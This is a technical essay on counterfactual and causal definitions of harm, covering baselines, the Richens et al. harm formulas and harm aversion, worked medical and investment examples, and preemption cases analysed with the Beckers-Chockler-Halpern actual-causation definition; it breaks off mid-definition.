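# Counterfactual and causal definitions of harm, and how they treat prevented harms

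## What harm is measured against

A definition of harm states when an event or an action leaves a person worse off. Doctors promise to do no harm, John Stuart Mill based his liberalism on a harm principle, and courts award damages for harm. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to define the term for decades, and computer scientists have joined them more recently because software now helps make medical decisions and steers cars, and its designers want it to avoid harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposal for an AI Act. They also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who surveyed the attempts to define harm, found "a mess", and suggested that philosophers replace it with better-behaved notions.

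Most definitions of harm compare how a person fared with another way she might have fared. It is hard to choose that comparison, especially when somebody prevents an injury or could have prevented one. Suppose a loaded cart is rolling downhill towards Bob, who has his back to it. In one version, Alice watches and does nothing, and the cart breaks Bob's leg. In another, she jams a wedge under the wheel and Bob never notices. In a third, she has no wedge, so she prevents the broken leg by causing a smaller injury. She either shoves Bob clear and he sprains his wrist, or kicks the cart off course and it bruises Carol.

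Each version raises a question that a definition of harm should answer. Does Alice harm Bob when she merely fails to prevent his injury? When she prevents it, does she benefit him or only refrain from harming him? When she prevents it by force, does sparing Bob a broken leg offset the sprained wrist she gave him, and could it ever offset Carol's bruise?

### The counterfactual comparative account

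The most common approach, the counterfactual comparative account, measures harm against what would have happened otherwise. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) also defines benefit this way, so that an event benefits a person if and only if she would have been worse off without it.

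The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the counterfactual account of harm its influential form in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986), an article about lawsuits in which people claim that someone wronged them by letting them be born. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, lists Feinberg's conditions. For A to harm B, A must act (omissions count), and the action must be faulty and indefensible, adversely affect B's interests, and violate B's rights. The counterfactual condition is that B's interest must also be in a worse condition than it would be in "had A not acted as he did".

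Later writers mostly kept that last condition and dropped the moral ones. In *Harm* (2015), Hanna says an event is harmful overall for a person if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. In *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Klocksiem calls the account a main contender but concedes that it tends to count harmless omissions as harms. Wingårdh argues against counterfactual accounts in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (July 2026), but still describes them as the dominant ones.

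Hanna's word "overall" matters for the third version of the story. Bob's sprained wrist is a pro tanto harm, meaning it is bad for him in one respect, but the shove leaves him better off overall because he would otherwise have broken his leg. People who disagree about whether Alice harmed Bob may have different senses of harm in mind. Hanna takes the account to define overall harm, while Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, reads it as a definition of harm in some respect.

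### A causal model of the cart

A claim about what would have happened is imprecise without specifying how the outcome depends on the action. Computer scientists specify this with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each one that determines its value from its causes. Some causes are background factors set outside the model. Once their values are fixed, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

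Two variables are enough for Alice and Bob. Let A be 1 if Alice wedges the wheel and 0 if she leaves it alone. Let Y be 1 if Bob ends up unhurt and 0 if the cart breaks his leg. To make the example slightly more interesting, put the cart at rest on the slope, with a brake that fails 30% of the time. The brake is a background factor, E, equal to 1 if it fails, and nobody can see its state in advance. Alice's own decision comes from other background factors that have nothing to do with the brake. The equation for Bob is then

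Y = 1 − E × (1 − A)

so that he is hurt only when the brake fails and the wedge is missing.

An intervention on this model sets a variable and ignores whatever normally determines it. If A is set to 0, Alice leaves the wheel alone regardless of her inclinations, and Bob gets hurt with probability 0.3. Setting A to 1 reduces that probability to zero. A large, well-run trial of wedges would produce the same figures.

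A counterfactual takes more steps to work out, because it concerns a particular afternoon whose outcome is already known. Suppose Alice left the wheel alone and the cart broke Bob's leg. The first step is to infer the background from those facts. The leg could only have broken if the brake failed, so E was 1. Keeping E at 1, setting A to 1 and solving the equation again gives Y = 1, which means Bob would have been unhurt had Alice wedged the wheel. The model gives this result with certainty, rather than with a probability of 0.3 or 0.7. If instead Alice left the wheel alone and Bob was unhurt, the brake must have held, and wedging the wheel would have made no difference.

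Richens and colleagues stress that data alone cannot supply this counterfactual answer, because nobody can observe the same Bob at the same moment with and without the wedge. The answer comes from the equations of a causal model, and two people who write different equations can reach different verdicts on the same facts. Beckers and colleagues accept this. In their view, a causal model doesn't settle an argument about harm, but the parties need one to identify what they disagree about.

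This calculation is the but-for test, which lawyers have long used to establish causation. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the event. Alice's leaving the wheel alone was a but-for cause of the broken leg. The test is known to fail when a second threat would have caused the same outcome. Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with a broader notion, actual causation, which allows some facts to be held fixed while the event changes.

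Causation alone doesn't amount to harm, though. Alice's wedge is a but-for cause of Bob being unhurt, which isn't a harm. The model also needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person concerned. Say that Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.8 if he has a sprained wrist and 0 if he has a broken leg. Beckers and colleagues use the same scale, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The numbers usually reflect the person's own preferences, but they don't have to. Beckers and colleagues suggest that one might use a parent's view of what is good for a child to decide whether the parent harms the child by refusing ice cream.

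On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone when it is a but-for cause of the actual outcome rather than some other outcome, and that other outcome has higher utility. In the two-variable model, Alice therefore harms Bob by leaving the wheel alone when the brake fails, and benefits him by wedging it. Many people will find the first verdict too harsh, but it is unavoidable in this model because A has only two values, so wedging the wheel is the only thing Alice could have done instead.

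If Alice has a third option, the counterfactual account gives no verdict until someone adds to it. Suppose the cart is rolling and Alice has a wedge, but she shoves Bob anyway, spraining his wrist and leaving him at 0.8. If she hadn't shoved him, she might have done nothing, leaving him at 0, or used the wedge, leaving him at 1. He is better off than in the first case and worse off than in the second, and the phrase "had she not acted as she did" doesn't specify which one to use for the comparison.

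### Four baselines

The missing piece is a baseline, meaning whatever the actual outcome is up against. Writers on harm have proposed four main kinds.

- A **default action** is something the agent might have done instead, such as doing nothing or following the clinical guideline.
- A **default utility** is a level of well-being below which a person's outcome can count as harm.
- An **earlier state** is how the person was before the event.
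- The **best available option** is whichever of the agent's possible actions would have left the person best off.

The table lists Bob's utility in each version of the story beside each baseline. Alice has a wedge in the first two versions but not in the third.

| Baseline | Alice stands by (Bob at 0) | Alice wedges the wheel (Bob at 1) | Alice shoves Bob (Bob at 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action: do nothing | equal | 1 above | 0.8 above |
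| Default utility: being unhurt | 1 below | equal | 0.2 below |
| Earlier state: Bob before the cart | 1 below | equal | 0.2 below |
| Best available option | 1 below | equal | equal |

Under these definitions, a shortfall in the table is a harm only if Alice's conduct brings it about. Arguments will arise because the top row is the only one in which Bob has no shortfall if Alice stands by, and the only one in which rescuing him leaves him above the baseline.

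Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action. Harm is, roughly, how much better the person would have done under the default. They take the default to depend on the question being asked. A drug trial compares a treatment with a placebo, while an inquiry into negligence compares a doctor's decision with standard practice. They offer no general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm, whatever follows.

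Measuring harm against inaction has its own difficulties. Daniel Immerman's Worse than Nothing Account defines harm this way, and Risberg and Johansson (2025) argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the account breaks down when an agent does several things at once. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a safety check on AI systems that uses a similar baseline. The check compares releasing an answer with withholding it, on the explicit assumption that withholding is the cautious choice. The paper leaves situations where silence carries risk, which are those where someone could have prevented a harm, to a separate analysis.

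Beckers and colleagues measure harm against a default utility. In their definition, an event harms a person when it is an actual cause of an outcome that is both below the default and worse than an alternative. They let the default vary with context and expect people to argue about it. On their view, two people who disagree over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanasia may agree about every fact and differ only about the default. Richens and colleagues object that a threshold of this kind treats some states as bad in themselves. A thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich. This objection would defeat a single threshold for everybody, but it is much weaker against one that varies, because one can set the lottery winner's default at the full jackpot. The threshold then amounts to a comparison with what the winner would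 have had without the theft.

The case for measuring harm against the person's earlier state rests on examples like one that Feinberg discussed. A negligent taxi driver has a collision, the passenger breaks a leg and misses his flight, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The passenger is better off because of the collision, so by the counterfactual condition the driver didn't harm him. Feinberg answered that the passenger was worse off for the short time between the collision and the plane crash, and that this was enough. Perry finds no good reason to end the comparison there. If the comparison is with everything that would have happened, it has to include the passenger's death. Comparing the passenger with how he was when he got into the taxi avoids this problem, because his leg was sound then and is broken now. Kamm (2003) poses the same choice as a question about liability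 for wrongful acts that both injure someone and prevent a greater injury.

Feinberg gave another example against measuring harm from a person's earlier state. Kidnappers detain a Miss America contestant on the day of the pageant, when she would have won the title and a million dollars. She is no worse off than she was the day before, but it would be odd to deny that they harmed her. Zhou, who defends the earlier state as the baseline, requires that the event cause the person to be worse off than before, so whether Alice harms Bob by standing by depends on whether an omission can cause a broken leg. Perry would allow the law to compensate someone whom another person had a duty to help, even if she is no worse off than before.

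The most demanding baseline is the best available option, under which anything less than the best Alice could do for Bob is a shortfall. Richens and colleagues get this baseline from their own definition by taking the largest harm over all possible default actions, and report that it is not the right measure in any of their examples. The philosopher Alastair Norcross takes the more radical position that no baseline is privileged. He holds that the basic facts are all comparisons, of the form that one act leads to a worse world for a person than another act would have. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) replies that people trying not to harm others, and courts hearing injury claims, need a definite answer about whether a particular act harmed a particular person.

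### Harm to whom, and whether it was wrong

All these definitions assess harm to a particular person. When Alice kicks the cart towards Carol, she harms Carol, who gets a bruise she would not otherwise have had, but not Bob, who escapes a broken leg. The counterfactual comparative account does not subtract one effect from the other, so Alice still harmed Carol even if someone judges that Bob's leg mattered more than Carol's bruise and that Alice did the right thing.

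Feinberg's original conditions for harm required fault and a violation of rights, so they combined the judgment that someone was harmed with the judgment that someone did wrong. Perry removes both requirements. He argues that A has harmed B if A's action sets back B's interests, however careful A was. A definition that required fault would also rule out strict liability, the legal doctrine that people can owe damages without having been at fault, without any argument against it. Hanna adds harms that involve no wrongdoer, such as those caused by explosions, earthquakes and justified lethal force in self-defence. He borrows Bradley's comparison of a boulder that falls on someone with a boulder that somebody pushes. The victim suffers the same harm either way, but only in the second case is anyone to blame.

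Hanna suspects that people are more willing to call an act harmful when they already think it wrong or its motive bad, which would distort many of the intuitions that philosophers use to test definitions. Judgments of harm can also distort judgments of wrongness. If harm is measured against a default of doing nothing, Alice does Bob no harm by watching the cart roll into him, and readers may conclude that she did nothing wrong. Richens and colleagues don't intend that conclusion, and they note that failing to benefit someone may also be morally reprehensible.

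## Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues introduce their default-action definition with two imaginary treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive. Treatment 1 cures 60%, and half of the remaining 40% recover on their own. Counting survivors in a trial doesn't distinguish the two treatments, and a computer program that only tries to maximise survival would rank them equally. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. They cite no survey of doctors, but the preference is easy to share. They want a definition of harm that accounts for it.

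### Three hidden traits

To work out who would have lived without treatment, Richens and colleagues build a structural causal model with three background factors. These are traits of the patient that the doctor can't see. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they recover on their own. Two in five are resistant to treatment 1, and one in five are allergic to treatment 2. The traits are independent, so a robust patient is as likely as anyone else to have the allergy. The equations for survival are then simple:

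- Without treatment, a patient lives if she is robust.
- With treatment 1, she lives if she is robust or not resistant.
- With treatment 2, she lives if she is not allergic.

The equations reproduce the survival rates of 50%, 80% and 80%. They also pair each patient's outcomes with and without treatment, which no trial can do. The pairs for every 1,000 patients are as follows.

| Outcome without treatment | Outcome with treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
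|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 500 | 400 |
| Dies | Lives | 300 | 400 |
| Lives | Dies | 0 | 100 |
| Dies | Dies | 200 | 100 |

Treatment 2 saves 100 more people than treatment 1 but kills 100 people who would otherwise have lived, so the survival rates match.

### The formulas for harm and benefit

The Richens definition compares what happened with what would have happened under the default action. Write a for the action taken and ā for the default, y for the actual outcome and y\* for a possible outcome under the default, and U for the patient's utility. The harm that the action caused is

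h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* under ā, given a and y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes y\*. The benefit has the same form with the two utilities swapped:

b(a, y) = Σ P(y\* under ā, given a and y) × max{0, U(a, y) − U(ā, y\*)}

The full version also conditions on the patient's circumstances, such as her medical history. The max keeps harm and benefit separate, so a possible outcome worse than the actual one adds nothing to the harm, and a better one adds nothing to the benefit.

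Let the default be no treatment, and let utility be 1 if the patient lives and 0 if she dies. A patient who takes treatment 2 and dies must have been allergic. Allergy is independent of robustness, so there is a 50% chance that she would have lived untreated, and the harm is 0.5. A patient who takes treatment 1 and dies can't have been robust, so she would have died anyway and the harm is 0.

A doctor choosing a treatment doesn't know the outcome, so she averages the harm over the possible outcomes. For treatment 2, the 20% chance of death times 0.5 gives an expected harm of 0.10. This equals the proportion of patients who would live without the treatment but die with it, 100 in 1,000.

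| Default: no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expected benefit | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The definition therefore distinguishes between two treatments with the same survival rate, and it favours the one that Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer. The figures depend on the default, and would be different for the same patients if the comparison were with treatment 1. Treatment 2 kills another 100 patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Their deaths don't count as harm here, although Richens and colleagues have a separate measure, direct harm, that can leave out what a second cause would have done.

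### Why the totals match

It is no accident that benefit minus harm comes to 0.30 for both treatments. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any action and any default,

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

so the expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. In the example, that gain is 0.8 − 0.5.

Suppose a patient's utility is u with the treatment and v under the default. If u is larger, her benefit is u − v and her harm is zero. If v is larger, her benefit is zero and her harm is v − u. Either way, benefit minus harm is u − v. The average of u − v over all patients is the average of u minus the average of v, so it doesn't depend on which u is paired with which v.

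A trial can measure the left-hand side of the equation, which needs only two averages, but the two terms on the right depend on how each patient would fare both with and without the treatment. A drug could save a hundred more people and kill a hundred more without changing the left-hand side. Some medical statisticians would use only the left-hand side. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, favour judging treatments by expected utility, and on that measure neither treatment does any harm compared with no treatment.

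### Giving harm extra weight

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm in a precise sense. It will accept any increase in expected harm that comes with an equal increase in expected benefit. Richens and colleagues call an agent harm-averse if it demands more benefit than that. They get this behaviour by replacing the utility U with a harm-penalized utility,

V = U − λh

where λ, the harm aversion, is the extra weight on harm. If λ is zero, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility, and if λ is negative it seeks out harm. Combined with the trade-off theorem, the definition gives

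E[V | a] = E[U | ā] + E[b | a] − (1 + λ) × E[h | a]

so each unit of benefit counts once and each unit of harm counts 1 + λ times. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, while treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. Any positive harm aversion breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1.

When the default is to do nothing, a death that the agent prevents is a benefit with a weight of 1, and a death that the agent causes is a harm with a weight of 1 + λ, so preventing one death doesn't offset causing another. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to two patients. It saves one who would have died without it and kills one who would have lived. One patient survives, the same number as if the doctor had done nothing, but the doctor's score is lower by λ.

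The asymmetry matters more when there is no harmless alternative. Treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80%, and it saves four people for each one it kills who would have lived untreated. If treatment 1 is unavailable, an agent with λ above 3 will withhold treatment 2, because 0.40 is then less than 0.10 × (1 + λ). Out of every 1,000 patients, 300 more will die than if the agent had treated them all, but the agent will have done no harm by this measure. Richens and colleagues suggest that medicine calls for a fairly large λ, and they try values up to 100.

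The extra weight applies only when a patient ends up worse off than she would have been under the default. If treatment 1 left everyone it saved with a permanent limp, its expected harm would still be 0, because the formula compares whole outcomes. The limp would slightly reduce its expected benefit.

### Three ways to manage an investment

Harm aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion, which is a common way to make automated decisions more cautious. Richens and colleagues separate the two with an example about money. Alice, now an investor, puts $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three things it could do:

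- multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K as well;
- make a clever trade that Alice didn't know about, which adds $10 to her return whatever the market does;
- cancel the investment and give her back $80.

The default action is to leave the investment as it is.

An assistant that maximises Alice's expected return sets K to 20. Her average return rises to $2,000, but the market return has roughly a one in six chance of being negative. In that case she loses twenty times as much as she otherwise would have, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000.

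A risk-averse assistant subtracts some multiple of the variance from the expected return, as standard portfolio theory recommends. It never makes the clever trade, whatever the multiple, even though the trade leaves Alice $10 better off in every case. It prefers to enlarge the investment if the multiple is small, and to cancel it if the multiple is above about 0.003, because cancelling removes all the variance. The variance includes market ups and downs that would have affected Alice anyway, and the assistant's objective does not separate those from the losses the assistant causes.

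A harm-averse assistant subtracts λ times the expected harm instead. The clever trade has zero expected harm, so it carries no penalty. Cancelling prevents some losses, but it also takes away the gains Alice would have made. With these figures, the formulas give cancelling an expected benefit of about $31 and an expected harm of about $51, so she loses $20 on average. Richens and colleagues show that the harm-averse assistant never cancels or reduces the investment.

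By their calculation, however, the harm-averse assistant switches to the clever trade only when λ exceeds about 11.9, and below that it sets K to 20. An assistant with a λ of 5, which counts a dollar of expected harm as heavily as six dollars of expected benefit, would still take the twentyfold gamble because its expected benefit is so large. Harm aversion stops the assistant from confusing its own effects with the market's, but it doesn't always protect Alice from a bet with good odds and ruinous losses.

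### A drug dose

Richens and colleagues also try their method on a real drug, the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They take the dose-response relationship from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who pooled five randomised trials in schizoaffective patients. The trials scored symptoms on 30 items, each rated from 1 to 7. Crippa and Orsini estimated that the average improvement over placebo peaks at 10.4 points, at about 19.3 mg a day.

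Richens and colleagues treat the improvement in symptoms as the patient's utility and a dose of zero as the default. With λ at 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the peak of the dose-response curve, the last few milligrams add little benefit but steeply increase the expected harm. Lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2% of the average effect halves the expected harm, and lowering it enough to lose 2% cuts the harm by 90%.

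These are percentages of a very small number. Putting the published parameters into the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points at the peak dose, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points. Under this model, about four patients in 1,000 would do worse at that dose than with no drug. A 90% reduction in expected harm is therefore less than a hundredth of a point on a scale that goes up to 210.

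The number also may not measure harm to patients. In Crippa and Orsini's model, the dose-response curve varies from one study to another, and the harm calculation treats this variation as a difference between patients. Individual patients varied far more, with standard deviations in their scores of 18 to 29 points within the trials' treatment groups. The model has a noise term for other variation, but it assumes that a patient's noise would be the same at any dose, so the noise cancels out of the harm. No trial can check that assumption. The utility also leaves out side effects, which Crippa and Orsini mention as the reason for choosing doses below the maximum. The example shows how to do the calculation, and that giving up a little of the effect can bring a large relative reduction in harm, but it isn't good evidence about how much aripiprazole to prescribe.

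### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

The trainers of a medical assistant could try to avoid counterfactuals by penalising a death after treatment 2 more heavily than a death after treatment 1, so that the assistant would choose treatment 1. Richens and colleagues consider this proposal, including the case where the penalties come from human feedback. In their example, an assistant manages a patient's health, and clinicians penalise it whenever its choices look harmful compared with standard treatment rules. The assistant seems safe and goes into wide use.

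They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that actually occurred. Expected utility, risk-averse objectives and rewards learned from feedback are all factual. They prove that no factual objective avoids harm in every environment.

Under the theorem's minimal definition, an action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available, since it causes more harm for no gain in survival. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if an agent could maximise it and still take a strictly harmful action. The theorem also assumes that the agent has the default action and at least two others. Finally, it assumes that outcomes matter to the user, meaning that for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better for the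 user than the worst outcome of the other. The assumption about outcomes is weak. A patient would violate it if she always preferred dying with treatment to surviving without it.

Given these assumptions, every factual objective becomes strictly harmful under some change in how outcomes depend on actions. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help. For plain expected utility, the result requires only the default action and one other.

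We can see why by imagining a second hospital where the drugs have swapped mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now kills the allergic patients and treatment 2 leaves those it can't cure as they were. The survival rates are still 50% for untreated patients and 80% for each drug. A factual objective ranks the treatments using only such data, so it must rank them the same way in both hospitals. If it prefers treatment 1, it is strictly harmful in the second hospital, and if it prefers treatment 2, it is strictly harmful in the first. If it is indifferent, it allows the harmful choice in both. The extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 works in the first hospital, but in the second it leads the assistant to choose the drug that kills people who would have lived. The general proof likewise constructs environments that have identical data but different amounts of harm.

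By contrast, harm-penalized utility with a positive λ is not strictly harmful in any environment. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would score higher, and the agent would choose it.

The theorem shows that a bad change exists, but not that one is likely. In both hospitals, the same number of patients survive whichever drug the assistant chooses, so its mistake affects who dies but not how many. Richens and colleagues also assume that the harm-averse agent knows the causal model of its new environment. Survival data can't distinguish the two hospitals, however many patients they cover, so a harm-averse agent that had to learn the model from those data alone would be as likely to pick the wrong drug as one with a factual objective. Its advantage comes from knowing the mechanism, which it has to learn from another source, such as a laboratory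 test for the allergy.

### When nobody knows the causal model

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study losses that depend on the outcomes under every available option, not only the chosen one. They prove that, even when treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, data can determine the average loss if and only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of a single option. The harm penalty fails this condition because it applies to a patient who would live without the treatment and die with it, so it depends on two outcomes at once.

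In one of Koch and Imai's examples, a judge can release an arrestee, release him under supervision or detain him until trial. The judge may want an extra penalty for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime that supervision would have prevented. No data can determine how often that happens, because it depends on two outcomes for the same person. Data can determine how often the judge detains someone who would have committed no crime if released, because that depends on only one outcome. The extra penalty for failing to prevent a harm is therefore the part of the loss that the judge can't estimate.

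Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a causal model, or a good approximation to one, and that any mistakes in the model will affect their results. They point to deep-learning systems that approximate causal models in areas such as medical imaging. Where no model is available, they suggest using the largest harm consistent with the data. For example, the share of patients who would live untreated but die if treated can't be larger than the share who live untreated or the share who die treated. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026) extend this kind of calculation in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*. They derive bounds on counterfactual quantities without a full causal graph, and prove that these are the tightest bounds their data allow.

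An agent that uses the upper bound will never exceed its chosen ratio of harm to benefit, but it may withhold a good treatment. For both treatments the bound is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.2, so the agent has to act as though, in every 1,000 patients, either drug might kill 200 who would otherwise have lived. With λ above 1.5 it refuses both drugs, including Treatment 1, which harms nobody and would have saved 300 patients in every 1,000.

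## Harms and rescues that would have happened anyway

Bradley argues against the counterfactual comparative account with a case in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him if he had still been alive. Batman would have died at almost the same moment without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley thinks that it obviously did, and that what the cannonball would have done is irrelevant.

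Richens and colleagues give an example in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him of them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs whatever Alice did, so by the comparative account she hasn't harmed him. She could even claim some credit for preventing Eve's robbery.

Philosophers call it preemption when one event causes an outcome that another event would otherwise have caused. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp, which may belong to refugees or to rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone's software considers only the refugees' expected utility. Bombing might save the refugees and can't leave them worse off, so the drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be theirs. On the comparative account, the drone has harmed none of them, because the rebels would have killed them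 anyway.

Nobody else has harmed them either, since the rebels never attacked. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, quotes the philosopher Neil Feit, who points out that the account seems to leave such cases with no harmful event and calls these results "disastrous".

### Defending the comparative account

Hanna defends the account by arguing that the heart attack was a pro tanto harm to Batman, but wasn't harmful overall unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. He draws on Bradley's concession that if Batman had known one or the other was about to kill him, he would have had little reason to care which. Hanna reaches the same verdict when one person's free act preempts another's, so on his view Alice's robbery harms Bob in one respect but not overall.

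Even the claim about pro tanto harm needs defending. Suppose two bullets hit a man at the same instant, and either would have killed him painlessly. His death is bad for him because it deprives him of the rest of his life, but neither bullet alone deprived him of that, since the other would have killed him anyway. Hanna therefore counts an event as a pro tanto harm if it belongs to a group of events that together deprive the person of something good. The two bullets form such a group, and so do the heart attack and the cannonball.

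Feit's account of plural harm is the best-known version of this idea. Several events together harm a person if they are the smallest group such that she would have been better off had none of them occurred. The account is harder to apply to Alice and Eve because Eve's robbery never took place, so the group has to include something that did happen, such as Eve's decision to rob Bob. Alice's robbery and Eve's decision then harm Bob together, although neither harms him alone and Eve never went near his clubs.

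Norcross's case of the basketball coach Bobby Knight is harder to handle. Knight flies into a rage at a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Without the anger management he has been practising, he would have dismembered Phil. On the comparative account, the choking therefore benefits Phil. Feit's group would consist of the choking and Knight's rage. But if Knight would have left Phil alone had he not been angry, the smallest group is just the rage, and the choking is not part of the harm.

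Hanna agrees that the comparative account gets this case wrong if Knight is in control of himself, and he proposes a different rule for free acts. The rule compares Phil's actual fate with what would have happened if Knight had not freely done anything of the same type, and the agent's most basic intention determines the type. Knight's basic intention was to hurt Phil, and his intention to restrain himself was secondary. Phil would have been better off if Knight hadn't tried to hurt him, so the choking harms Phil overall. The rule assumes that people who act freely could have acted otherwise, and Hanna says that anyone who rejects this assumption should keep the original account.

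Immerman replies with a variation in which Knight sincerely believes that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he hadn't been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him by hitting him with a bat, which would have been worse than the choking. Under Hanna's rule the choking is then harmless, but Phil's injuries are the same as before.

Immerman reports that Johansson and Risberg found serious flaws in all the recent defences of the comparative account. Some defenders say that the choking was a necessary evil, or that it only seems harmful because people have a different comparison in mind. Johansson and Risberg repeatedly object that if Knight could have left Phil alone but wouldn't have, the fact that he would have done something worse seems a poor reason to say he did no harm. They recommend "abandonment of the counterfactual account, and not further modification".

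Immerman instead compares the choking with Knight doing nothing, which would have left Phil in peace, so Knight harmed him. This baseline has more trouble with preemption by a second agent. If Alice had done nothing, Eve would have taken the clubs, so the same test implies that Alice did no harm. Doing nothing works as a baseline for Knight because the worse alternative was something he himself would have done.

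*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* traces all these objections to the mistake of judging every act by the same criterion. It proposes that a situation raises a question about what is good for a person, and that only some of the agent's possible acts are relevant to that question. A later paper, *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026), argues that philosophers have overlooked the real significance of these cases, and raises a new challenge based on metaphysical as well as counterfactual dependence. Not all critics of the comparative account rely on such examples. Wingårdh thinks objections from special cases have limited force.

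### Actual causes

Preemption is an old problem in the theory of causation. The philosopher David Lewis used it to argue that one event can cause another that would have happened anyway. Beckers and colleagues therefore take a definition from that field, which Halpern developed from earlier work with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and adapt it to compare specific alternatives. X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of an outcome φ rather than φ′ if it meets three conditions:

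- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set of variables W such that, if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value, φ′ would have happened instead of φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. A cause may consist of several events together, so AC3 removes any that contribute nothing.

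To apply this to Batman, let H be 1 if he has a heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits him. Let S be 1 if he dies of the heart attack, K be 1 if the cannonball kills him, and D be 1 if he is dead. The equations are

S = H

K = C × (1 − S)

D = 1 if S or K is 1, and 0 otherwise

The second equation captures the order of events, because a cannonball can't kill a man who is already dead.

1. In the story, H and C are both 1. So S is 1, K is 0 and D is 1.
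2. For the but-for test, set H to 0 and solve again. Now S is 0, so K is 1 and D is still 1. Batman dies either way.
3. For AC2, set H to 0 but hold K at 0, its actual value. Then S and K are both 0, so D is 0 and Batman lives.

The heart attack is therefore an actual cause of his death. The cannonball isn't, because removing it leaves S at 1, and he still dies even when other variables are held at their actual values.

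The answer depends on S and K being in the model. Suppose the only equation is that Batman is dead if H or C is 1. Then neither event passes the test alone, and the smallest cause of his death is the heart attack and the cannonball together. The two simultaneous bullets are likewise a cause only together, which is close to Feit's plural harm.

Beckers and colleagues write that everybody now accepts that causation goes beyond the but-for test. But Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, argues that a simple counterfactual theory that compares specific alternatives is defensible, even though intuition goes firmly against it in some preemption cases. Those who want a broader definition haven't agreed on one. Hitchcock (2007) found none of the many attempts to deal with preemption entirely satisfactory. Andreas and Günther (2022),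 in *Actual Causation*, claim that their analysis covers preemption, overdetermination and "switches", among other cases. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, claim that no earlier definition based on structural causal models handles both switches and preemption.

In a switch version of the runaway cart example, Alice pulls a lever that sends the cart down the left track instead of the right, and both tracks lead to Bob. Most people would say that the lever made no difference to him. Let L be 1 if the cart comes down the left track and R be 1 if it comes down the right. But if R is held at its actual value of 0 and Alice doesn't pull the lever, no cart reaches Bob, so pulling the lever is an actual cause of his injury. The equations have the same form as those for Alice's robbery and Eve's, so a definition based only on the equations has to treat the lever and the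 robbery alike.

### From causes to harms

The BCH definition, named after the initials of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, adds utilities to actual causation. The model includes a variable O for the person's outcome, a utility u for each possible outcome, and a default utility d. An event X = x that leads to the outcome o harms the person if there is some alternative x′ for which two conditions hold:

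- H1: u(o) < d, so the outcome is below the default.
- H2: There is an outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o), such that X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of o rather than o′.

The event strictly harms the person if, for the same alternative, it also meets a third condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from x′ with no other variables held fixed.

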